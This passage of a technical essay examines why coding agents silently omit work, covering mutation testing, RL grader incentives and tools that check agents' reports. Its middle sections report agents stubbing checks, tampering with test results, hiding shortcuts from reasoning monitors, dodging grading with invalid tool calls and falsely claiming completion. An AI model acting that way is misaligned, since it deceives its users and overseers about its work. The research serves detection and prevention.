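3. The tool or a person sets aside equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program. No test could detect these.
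4. The mutation score is the number of detected mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent.

The table shows ten mutants of the refund code and the results of the agent's two tests.

| No. | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete the permission check | Survives |
| 2 | Delete the call to the balance check | Detected |
| 3 | Change `>` to `>=` in the balance check | Survives |
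| 4 | Change `>` to `<` in the balance check | Detected |
| 5 | Add earlier refunds to the balance instead of subtracting them | Survives |
| 6 | Change `== "safe"` to `!= "safe"` | Detected |
| 7 | Delete the payment | Detected |
| 8 | Delete the email | Detected |
| 9 | Make the fraud check return an empty string | Detected |
| 10 | Replace the condition `fraud_check(...) == "safe"` with `True` | Equivalent |

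The tests detect six of the ten mutants, and one is equivalent, so the mutation score is 6 / (10 − 1), or about 67%. The other three survive because no test tries a refund by someone without permission, a refund of the full amount, or a refund on an order that already has one. Tests for these cases would raise the score to 100%, even though the shop would still have no fraud check.

Mutation testing treats the program's current behaviour as correct. Mutant 9 makes the stub return the wrong text, so the payment doesn't go through and a test fails. The failure makes the stub look well tested, even though the tests only check that it keeps approving refunds.

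Mutant 10 is more revealing. If the fraud check worked, replacing the condition with `True` would let suspicious refunds through, and a test could detect that. Here the change makes no difference because the stub always returns "safe". A developer who investigates why no test can detect this mutant, instead of discarding it as equivalent, will find the stub.

Mutation testing can also expose the gap left by a skipped test. Suppose a line in the payment service records each request so that the service can recognize repeats. If the agent skips the only test for repeated requests, a mutant without that line will survive.

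### Emptying whole functions

Extreme mutation removes the entire body of a function or method. If the function has to return something, the tool inserts a fixed value such as true, false or 0. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) calls a method pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none fails when its body is removed.

One example is a small calculator whose stored value starts at 0. One method adds a number to the value, and another reports whether the value is even. The only test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. This test runs every line and branch, but it would also pass if the programmer had forgotten to write the adding method's body, because the value would stay at 0, which is also even.

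Niedermayr and colleagues analysed 14 open-source Java projects and found that between 2% and 71% of the analysed methods were pseudo-tested, depending on the project. The average was 11% in the six projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 35% in the eight where they used system tests, which run the complete program. A system test may run hundreds of methods and check only the final output, so it can easily pass even when one of them does nothing.

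Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, found pseudo-tested methods in all 21 Java projects they examined. Of 28,808 methods, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. One test sent data through a method that should have copied it to two places, then checked that the two copies matched. When the researchers emptied the method, both copies were empty and still matched, so the test passed.

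Developers from three of the projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the researchers and thought only 30 were worth more testing. The rate of pseudo-tested methods therefore overstates how much important behaviour goes unchecked.

Extreme mutation is well suited to detecting hollow implementations because its mutants are stubs. If the tests pass on such a mutant, they can't distinguish a working function from an empty one. Ordinary mutation testing can miss this weakness. In the Java library jsoup, Vera-Pérez and colleagues found a method with 69 ordinary mutants, all of which the tests detected because they crashed the program. Yet the tests still passed when the researchers removed the method's whole body. *Building to the Test* used the same idea when it emptied library methods to show that the demo didn't depend on them.

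However, extreme mutation is better at finding weak tests than at finding stubs an agent has already written. Vera-Pérez and colleagues excluded empty methods and methods that return a fixed value, because emptying them has little or no effect. Their tool would therefore skip the agent's fraud check. Without that exclusion, the tool would make the check return an empty string or "A", no payment would go out, and the tool would count the check as tested.

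The method would work better on a finished fraud check that returned true for a safe refund and false for a suspicious one. The agent's two tests would fail on a mutant that always returned false, but they would pass on one that always returned true, which is the same stub the agent wrote. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021), an industrial case study, calls a function like this "partially tested". For permission checks and fraud checks, a developer should take that label as seriously as "pseudo-tested", because the surviving mutant approves everything.

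### Whether the scores predict fault detection

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examined whether test suites with higher coverage detect more faults. The study drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. It then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants the suite detected.

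Coverage and the share of detected mutants were closely related when test suite size was ignored. For statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, Kendall's tau ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 (1 means both measures rank the suites identically). But larger suites run more code and detect more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was generally low to moderate, and for the date library Joda Time it was close to zero. Branch coverage and a stricter measure correlated no better than statement coverage.

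Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but is a poor target for test quality. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a mutation researcher's response to online discussions of the study, stresses that raw coverage was still strongly related to the mutation score. In an agent's pull request, low coverage is a good reason to worry, whether the agent wrote too few tests or poor ones, but high coverage is weak evidence that the tests would detect a fault.

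That study used mutants in place of real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested whether this is reasonable in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They used 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs, and compared pairs of test suites that differed only by the one test that exposed the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with that test should also detect more mutants.

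This happened for 73% of the faults. The additional test raised the mutation score in 75% of all 480 pairs of suites, but raised statement coverage in only 46%. Among thousands of automatically generated suites, those with higher mutation scores tended to be better at detecting the real faults, and in four of the five programs the mutation score was a significantly better predictor than coverage.

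For the other 95 faults, the test that exposed the fault detected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues thought that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of these, for example by swapping two inputs of the same type. They found no suitable kind of mutant for the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults. To fix 37 of those 63, the developers had to modify or rewrite an incorrect algorithm. Others involved unnecessary code, numerical overflow or a call to the wrong one of two similar functions.

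The 73% figure is too optimistic for omissions because the researchers made their mutants from the corrected programs. In one case, the developers had fixed a fault by adding a missing `return false;`. A tool that deletes statements could recreate the fault by removing that line from the corrected program. But the faulty program doesn't contain the line, so a developer who has only that version can't use the tool to produce a mutant that points to the omission.

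### Using mutants to write tests

Surviving mutants can also guide test writing. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a written concern, such as an earlier privacy bug. A language model adds a similar bug to existing code, and the system keeps the mutant if it builds and passes all existing tests. In a separate prompt, the model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original code. If it decides they differ, it writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

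In late 2024, Meta applied the system to 10,795 classes of Android code. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests didn't detect, judged 4,660 of them not equivalent, and generated 571 new tests. A filter that kept only tests that raised line coverage would have discarded 277 of these, because they ran no new lines. In trials with the WhatsApp and Messenger teams, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, although they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Acceptance shows that the engineers found the tests useful, but not that the tests later caught real bugs.

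*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that a method that repeatedly gives the model feedback about mutants achieved mutation scores of about 89% on two collections of small Java programs.

### How strong agents' own tests are

Agents can now write tests that score better than many human-written ones. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the tests from 240 open-source projects, had three agents write new ones, and scored each suite on up to 120 mutants per project. They also replaced every function with a stub and counted the tests that still passed.

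| Author of the tests | Average mutation score | Tests that still passed with stubs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 82% | 13.5% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 78% | 12.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72% | 8.1% |
| The projects' developers | 63% | 10.7% |

The agents' advantage shrank as projects grew, and Codex did about as well as the developers on projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines. The projects were all open source, and companies often have more mature tests, so the human scores may be low by professional standards. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) compared Claude's tests with human-written ones using four methods, two of which used mutation testing, and found them broadly comparable.

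Pasternak and colleagues also examined the agent's reasoning in 675 runs with Codex. In 15% of the runs, they found evidence that it had not read relevant code or had knowingly left out something it could have tested. In 11%, the finished tests had faulty expectations. Some required behaviour the agent had recognized as wrong, and others had assertions too weak to check the intended property.

A test that requires wrong behaviour can raise the mutation score, because it fails whenever a mutant changes that behaviour. If the refund agent wrote a test requiring the fraud check to return "safe" for a stolen card, that test would detect mutant 9. The high scores are therefore good evidence that agents' tests would detect later changes to the code, but weaker evidence that they would detect an omission in the original code.

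*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested agents under conditions closer to the second problem. It gave them detailed written specifications of 165 applications, but no code, and asked for complete test suites. The applications had an average of 74 mutants each, and each mutant violated one written requirement. A mutant counted as detected only if the test that failed on it passed on the correct program.

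The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, detected 55.5% of the mutants, and the weakest of the six, running GPT-5.6 Luna, detected 19.3%. Misunderstanding the specifications doesn't seem to be the main reason agents missed mutants. With Claude Opus 5, 96% of the tests were correct, and programs the agent wrote from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program to run raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

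The agents often tested the main feature but not the combinations and special cases in the specification. One specification required a search command to accept several files. The mutant ignored the second file, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed this because its test supplied only one. In another case, Claude Opus 5 requested a script for a particular command-line program but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the right commands, so a script for a different program passed.

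These scores aren't comparable with those of Pasternak and colleagues, whose agents could read the code and whose mutants were generic small changes. Egashira and colleagues chose mutants that few of the reference tests could detect. Their specifications were also unusually detailed. On 30 applications, replacing these specifications with the developers' own documentation reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%. An agent that gets only a short request will probably do worse than the agents in the main results.

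### Running cost and equivalent mutants

Coverage requires only one run of the tests, but mutation testing can require thousands. If a test suite takes five minutes, running it in full on 1,000 mutants takes about 83 hours on one machine. Tools save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line, and developers can limit the mutants to the code in a pull request. Extreme mutation takes much less time because it makes only one or a few mutants per function. Niedermayr and colleagues could use it to analyse a medium-sized project within a few hours. *Descartes* (2018), which presents a tool for extreme mutation, describes the technique as a possible compromise between coverage and full mutation testing.

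Equivalent mutants also take up people's time. No program can identify all of them, so someone may have to study each surviving mutant to decide whether a test is missing. At Meta, the language model missed about half of the equivalent mutants, but adding simple preprocessing raised the share identified to 96%. The problem matters less when generating tests, because a test that passes on the original and fails on a mutant proves that the mutant isn't equivalent.

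Inozemtseva and Holmes avoided manual inspection by treating as equivalent every mutant that the developers' full test suite missed. This was practical for comparing random parts of the same suite, but it would be misleading for judging an agent's tests. In the refund example, it would remove mutants 1, 3 and 5 along with the truly equivalent one, raising the score from 67% to 100%.

Even a correct score of 100% may not be worth pursuing. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* suggests that detecting every mutant is neither practical nor desirable, partly because some mutants lead to tests of little value. In the refund service, a surviving mutant in the permission check deserves attention, but one that changes an email's wording may not.

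### Code that was never written

Coverage tools count existing lines of code and mutation tools change them, so neither can flag the missing audit log. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) covers this class of fault in code, design and requirements. The missing audit log is an omission in the code, since the request clearly asked for it. The shop also never explained what makes a refund suspicious, which is an omission in the requirements.

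*Understanding Your Coverage Data* (Google Testing Blog, 2008) describes a function that can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The code that calls it handles only the fatal error and otherwise assumes success, so tests for those two outcomes give 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug without adding any coverage, so anyone judging tests by coverage might discard it as redundant. The structural testers in Basili and Selby's experiment had the same difficulty with the plotting program, which had no code for negative values.

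Mutation testing doesn't solve this. A commenter on johndcook, who had built a testing tool, writes that such tools weren't very successful at signaling faults of omission. Leaving work out can even improve the scores. The tests run all eight lines of the refund code. If the agent had added a ten-line audit log that no test ran, line coverage would have fallen from 100% to 44% (8 of 18 lines). A developer who looked only at coverage would prefer the version without the log.

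Batchelder quotes Marick's advice that coverage tools help only if people use them to "enhance thought, not replace it". Here, the developer needs to go back to requirement 7, which says that an audit log records who refunded what, and when. A test can check each part of that sentence:

```
def test_refund_enters_audit_log():
    refund(order, 20, staff)
    entry = audit_log.latest()
    assert entry.staff == staff.name
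    assert entry.order == order.number
    assert entry.amount == 20
    assert entry.time == clock.now()
```

This test fails on the agent's code because there is no audit log to read. A test of requirement 6 using a refund that the fraud check should block would also fail, even though it would run only lines the existing tests already cover.

A developer could also look for missing code the way *TestSuiteBench* creates its mutants, by asking an agent to change the program so that it violates a particular requirement. If the refund service has no code for requirement 7, the agent should find nothing to break. Egashira and colleagues used only working programs, so their results don't show how reliably an agent would report that it found nothing.

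Once the audit log exists, ordinary mutation testing becomes useful again. For example, a tool could delete the line that stores the time of the refund. If the tests still passed, the developer would know that no test checks the "when" in requirement 7.

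## Why grading by results can reward a hidden gap

A coverage tool can't flag an audit log that nobody wrote, and the graders that score agents during training can also miss omissions. If they detect faulty work more reliably than missing work, training may teach agents to leave out whatever they might get wrong.

### Reinforcement learning and its graders

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. A habit that tends to occur in those attempts therefore becomes more common, whether or not the model understands the grader or intends to please it.

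Outcome-based grading scores an attempt by its final result or report, not by the steps the agent took. Coding tasks are usually graded with a test suite. For work that can't be tested automatically, the grade may come from a person, another language model with a list of criteria, or a signal from users, such as whether they keep the code. *The Verification Horizon* points out that running tests on the final files shows whether a change passes, but not how the agent arrived at it.

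A grader can wrongly reject good work or wrongly accept bad work, and both mistakes affect what the agent learns in training. The hypothesis is that graders wrongly accept incomplete work more often than faulty work. A grader who tries the refund feature will notice if it crashes, but nothing on the screen will show that the audit log is missing.

The evidence for this gap is stronger for AI graders than for human ones. The language models that Fox and colleagues tested were much worse at marking down omissions than other errors, whereas the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught both about equally often.

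### An expected-loss model

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive could work. Suppose the agent has reached requirement 6, the fraud check, and has a 60% chance of building it correctly. If it tries and fails, the grader notices 90% of the time and then deducts 0.5 points. If it silently leaves a stub, the grader notices 20% of the time and then deducts 0.6 points. If it leaves the check out and says so, the grader always deducts 0.6 points.

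| Choice | Chance of a deduction | Deduction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the fraud check | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Leave it out silently | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Leave it out and say so | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Silent omission has the lowest expected loss and honest disclosure by far the highest, even though this grader deducts more for a missing part than for a faulty one. If *q* is the chance that the grader notices a silent omission, omitting and attempting have the same expected loss when 0.6*q* = 0.18, or *q* = 0.3. Below that rate, training favours silently omitting the part over attempting it.

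The model also predicts which parts an agent will skip. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected loss is 0.45(1 − *p*), which is below 0.12 only when *p* is above about 0.73. The agent would therefore build the easy parts and skip the hard ones. If the grader noticed only 10% of omissions, the threshold would rise to about 0.87, so the agent would skip more of the parts that are hard to check.

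Reducing the penalty for disclosure isn't enough in this example. Disclosure would score higher than silence only if the penalty were below 0.12. But it would then also score higher than attempting the task, and the agent would learn to give up openly on work it could probably have done.

Better detection solves this problem. If the grader noticed half of all silent omissions, the agent would lose 0.30 on average by staying silent, and the grader could deduct 0.25 for an omission the agent disclosed. The agent would then do best to attempt the fraud check. If it had no chance of succeeding, it would lose 0.45 by trying, so it would do best to admit that it couldn't build the check.

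A complete hidden test suite discourages an agent from leaving work out, but usually not from hiding the omission. A missing fraud check fails the tests just as a broken one does, so leaving it out gives the agent no advantage. However, tests usually don't cover the agent's report, so an agent that fails the fraud-check test loses nothing more by writing "all done".

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

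Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a more general theory in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training favours what they prefer. Their theory assumes that these people see only part of what happened and fill in the rest from their own beliefs, whereas the usual theory assumes that they see everything.

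Let *G* be the true value of an agent's work and *V* the value that the evaluator assigns to it. The evaluator may overestimate the work by an amount *E*⁺ or underestimate it by an amount *E*⁻, so:

*V* = *G* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

Training maximizes the average of *V* because the evaluator can't see *G*. Suppose training finds the behaviour with the highest *V*, but its *G* is lower than that of the best available behaviour. Since its *V* is at least as high, its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger. Compared with the best behaviour, the agent must have increased the evaluator's overestimation (*E*⁺), reduced the underestimation (*E*⁻), or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase deceptive inflation. They call the reduction overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work more visible.

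Suppose a refund task has eight requirements. One agent meets six and reports six, so its work is worth 6 and the evaluator gives it 6. Another meets five but reports meeting all eight, and the evaluator believes it. Its work is worth 5 but receives 8, an overestimate of 3, so training favours the worse agent. Lang and colleagues use the example of an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages to make a failed installation look successful.

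The theorem describes the behaviour that would score best, which a particular training run may never reach. It applies to hidden errors as well as omissions. It predicts omissions rather than errors only if evaluators are worse at noticing omissions, as in the numerical example.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the programs passed the simple tests evaluators wrote but failed more thorough ones.

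These models are old, and most of their failures were wrong answers rather than missing work. Smyth and colleagues cite later research by Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they think a grader rewards, sometimes in ways that make them less honest.

### Training with a weak and a strict grader

The best test of whether the grader causes the behaviour is to change only the grader. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this with logic puzzles about trains. The model is given the features of each train's cars and the direction the train travels, and has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

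The weak grader checked only whether the answer gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains and omitting the rule. The strict grader renamed the trains and cars before checking the answer, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule.

Helff and colleagues trained two identical models the same way except for the grader. With the weak grader, a gap between the model's scores on the two checks appeared midway through training and kept growing. With the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that a grader's failure to detect a missing required part can cause a model to leave it out, at least in puzzles of this kind.

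They also tested existing models, which took 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. This fits the expected-loss model, in which an attempt becomes less worthwhile as the chance of success falls. Some answers hid the list of names inside what a reader could mistake for a real rule, much as a reviewer could mistake the stubbed fraud check for a working one.

### Unwritten code that went unpunished

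*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Cursor developers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case closer to ordinary software work. They train the coding tool's model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the developers changed the reward.

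Composer also learned to avoid being graded. Its developers discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, and the model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting such attempts as failures.

Jackson and colleagues could see the reward and the change in behaviour, so their explanation is better founded than an outsider's guess, although they report no controlled comparison like the one by Helff and colleagues. The user can see a clarifying question, so these weren't silent omissions. They resemble the case in the expected-loss model where not doing the work carries too small a loss, and the agent gives up on work it might have completed.

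Real users can also reward a silent omission without knowing it. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team used a language model to extract feedback from 125,528 conversations with a coding assistant. The method counts it as implicit approval when a user accepts a result and moves on to a new requirement. A developer who hasn't noticed the missing audit log would therefore be counted as approving the work.

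Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of the reasons for negative feedback in these conversations, and misunderstanding for 21.1%. Omission was one of several categories that made up the remaining 22.3%. The assistant may have made more errors than omissions, or users may have been less likely to notice omissions, and the data aren't enough to separate these explanations. Learning from the feedback still improved performance. The team's best method solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations.

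### Grading the steps as well as the result

The Qwen Team also examined what its models did to pass tests during training. One model's pass rate was 60.0% overall, 72.3% in attempts where it had retrieved a ready-made solution, and 47.3% in attempts where it tampered with the expected test results. The rate with tampering may be lower because the team had already closed some loopholes, or because the model tampered mainly on hard tasks. When a shortcut raises the score, training on results alone will tend to reinforce it.

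The team then added a monitor that read the full action record and penalized suspicious steps. They regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows the effect on three benchmarks of software tasks.

| Average result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, with no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, with a shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |

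Without the monitor, the share of tasks passed with no flagged shortcut fell sharply late in training. The overall pass rate could stay high, so anyone watching only the test results could have missed the problem.

One weakness of this result is that the monitor used in training also counted the shortcuts afterwards, so a model that had learned to evade it would look honest. The experiment is still good evidence that grading the steps can change what a model learns. However, its monitor checked mainly for copied solutions, and a monitor for missing work would need to compare the action record with the request.

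### A penalty that taught silence

Penalizing the wrong evidence can make matters worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

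During the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

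In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. That silence was in the model's reasoning, not in a report to a user, but a grader that deducts points whenever an agent admits an omission could have the same effect on reports.

### o3 and training on impossible tasks

OpenAI trained its model o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning. In April 2025, Transluce reported that a pre-release version had claimed to run code on a laptop, which it could not do. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 that August, it said that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task because this can earn a high reward in training, an explanation close to this section's hypothesis.

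In one test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, and o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

For GPT-5, OpenAI added training on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model didn't have, and some tools were switched off or returned errors. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. This avoided rewarding the model for giving up on tasks it could have finished, because OpenAI knew in advance that an honest attempt couldn't succeed.

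The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training, because the two models differed in many other ways. The training also seems to have generalized only partly. In October 2025, GPT-5 still took shortcuts on most of the larger impossible tasks set by Zhong and colleagues, and later GPT models hid most of the gaps in their OverclaimBench reviews. A model that learns to admit it can't do an impossible task may not learn to admit that it skipped a tedious one. Researchers have since trained models to admit shortfalls when asked.

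### The parts that agents skip

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noticed a pattern that the expected-loss model would predict. Claude Opus 4.5 often left out parts of large tasks, typically ones that were harder or more likely to go wrong and that a program couldn't easily check. When Greenblatt asked for a small research project that reproduced a published experiment and tested some further ideas, the agent often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report.

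Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded the model for skipping parts where it might fail visibly and for not mentioning the omission. The agents were also reluctant to test a whole program end to end and preferred narrow tests they could be confident of passing. Greenblatt suspects that failing tests was associated with low rewards in training.

This is a case report by one experienced user, who gives no counts and had no access to the training data. Agents skipping hard parts is also weak evidence for the guess, because an agent that was unable to do those parts would leave them out too. Their silence about the gap is stronger evidence, since inability alone gives an agent no reason to hide it.

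### Other explanations

Goal misgeneralization could produce silent omissions even if no grader ever rewarded one. A model misgeneralizes when it learns an aim that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, if every training task had complete tests, an agent could learn to stop as soon as the tests passed. That would be harmless in training, but the agent could then leave out the audit log in a project whose tests didn't cover it.

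A sensible penalty can also generalize badly. Greenblatt suggests that the agent in the failed conversion to asynchronous code may have been reluctant to change the existing tests because training had penalized models for altering tests. Better graders might not prevent such failures if the training tasks don't resemble the work people later delegate.

Limited context may be another cause. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of room for more text. In training, attempts that ran past the limit may have failed, or the grader may have penalized long attempts. But Opus 4.6, which could take in a million tokens (pieces of text), tended to stop early, at around 500,000 to 700,000. Agents in OverclaimBench also skipped files when they had room to read them all. Lack of room therefore can't explain all the omissions, although a habit of stopping early could persist even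 when there is enough room.

Some of these gaps must come from plain inability, since agents overlook requirements and can't do some parts of a task. But they often seem to know when they are taking a shortcut. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted flaw in the data. Exploiting the flaw raised the visible score but didn't help with new data. The agents exploited it in 57.1% of runs. Six of the seven showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs where two AI judges agreed that they had cheated.

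The habit might also come from an earlier stage of training. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate text and example answers, rather than to reinforcement learning. They warn that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. If it does hold for work reports, agents may announce success partly because they learned to imitate reports of success.

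These explanations can all be partly true. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Applied to silent omissions, this method might show how much they result from graders missing gaps and how much from length penalties.

### Instructions, checklists and better AI graders

Users can't change how a model was trained, so they often try instructions instead. Prasad and colleagues added a rule against exploiting flaws in the data, but this only reduced cheating from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference (56.3% with the request and 55.6% without).

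Ozer and Nti's instruction to put the specification first worked much better, probably because it made clear which goal mattered more. The agents in BaitBench still had to raise a score, and most of the models were older. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

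Greenblatt tried stronger measures with Opus 4.5, which often ignored instructions to work thoroughly. Giving the agent a checklist to complete before finishing helped somewhat, as did having a second agent check whether the work followed the instructions, but the first agent sometimes excused gaps by citing time limits that didn't exist. Greenblatt then had the software block the agent from stopping until it said it had completed the checklist, and the agent sometimes said so falsely.

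Greenblatt estimates that measures tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another, but they made the work slower and more bloated. A very thorough checklist seemed to do more harm than good with Opus 4.6, because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps.

Model developers can also improve the grader. *The Verification Horizon* describes an AI evaluator for whole software projects that turns the specification into a checklist and checks the code against each item. At first it often read the code without running it and passed plausible but faulty work. It also sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or explained away failed tests.

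New instructions told the evaluator to run its own tests, try the whole program, leave the code alone and read only what it needed. It then picked the best of several versions of a project 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. Even more detailed rules lowered the rate to 59.6%, perhaps because the evaluator couldn't follow them all.

Using the better evaluator to select training projects had a modest effect. A model trained on 9,139 projects the evaluator had approved scored 23.5 on a benchmark of building whole projects, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number chosen at random. A model trained on all 19,050 projects scored 24.8.

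## Trials of automated checks on agents' reports

Developers can't retrain an agent, but they can use software to check its work report before relying on it. Most of these checks start from what the agent wrote, which limits what they can find.

### Comparing claims with the record

Suppose the refund agent had reported that every refund now goes through a fraud check and that the whole test suite passes. A checker can compare this report with the action record in five steps:

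1. Split the report into claims that the record could support or contradict. Here there are two, one about the fraud check and one about the tests.
2. Find the actions behind each claim. These are the edit that created `fraud_check` and the latest run of the tests.
3. Compare the scope. The output of the test run lists one skipped test, so "the whole test suite" goes too far.
4. Compare the timing. If the agent changed the payment code after that run, the results apply to an older version.
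5. Flag each claim that the record contradicts or doesn't support, and quote the relevant part of the record.

Scope and timing matter because false claims are often based on something that really happened. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran a code-checking tool but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". Those lines showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. In another session, an agent claimed that its fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent made the fix.

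The claim about the fraud check is harder to judge because the checker has to read the function to find out that it is a stub.

### FaithDetector

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced FaithDetector, which automates this comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model gets a complete report and the record of the work that led to it, but nothing that happened afterwards, such as a complaint from the user. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim the researchers had found in real sessions. The model returns a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons.

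The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims that their annotators had been able to settle, taken from 409 reports in their random sample. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Result | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 (recall) | 421 (87.0%) | 289 (59.7%) |
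| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector found more problems than the plain request and raised fewer false alarms, whereas stricter checkers often raise more. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected this difference, which the plain request missed.

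One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned npm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages. An agent reported that the installation had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The record showed that the file hadn't existed beforehand and that the installation had succeeded, but the agent never checked whether the file was there. The annotators accepted the claim because npm normally creates this file, while FaithDetector flagged it as unconfirmed.

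These results probably make the detector look slightly better than it is. Its developers wrote the annotation rules, and they acknowledge that the annotations could share errors with the detector. The test also left out claims the annotators couldn't settle, which may be the ones where a developer most needs help. Since the detector's instructions differed from the plain request in several ways, the comparison doesn't show how much the list of known problems contributed.

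### LEDGER

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) leave the verdict to a person and try to make the evidence easier to find. Their tool runs alongside a coding agent and turns its session into a graph. The lowest layer preserves the messages, commands and results. Above it, a language model groups these records into pieces of work and phases, and adds links labelled with relationships, such as a command producing a file, a test checking a change, or a result supporting a claim. A reviewer can start at a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original records.

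In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and reran the tests. Its final message mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which run had checked which behaviour.

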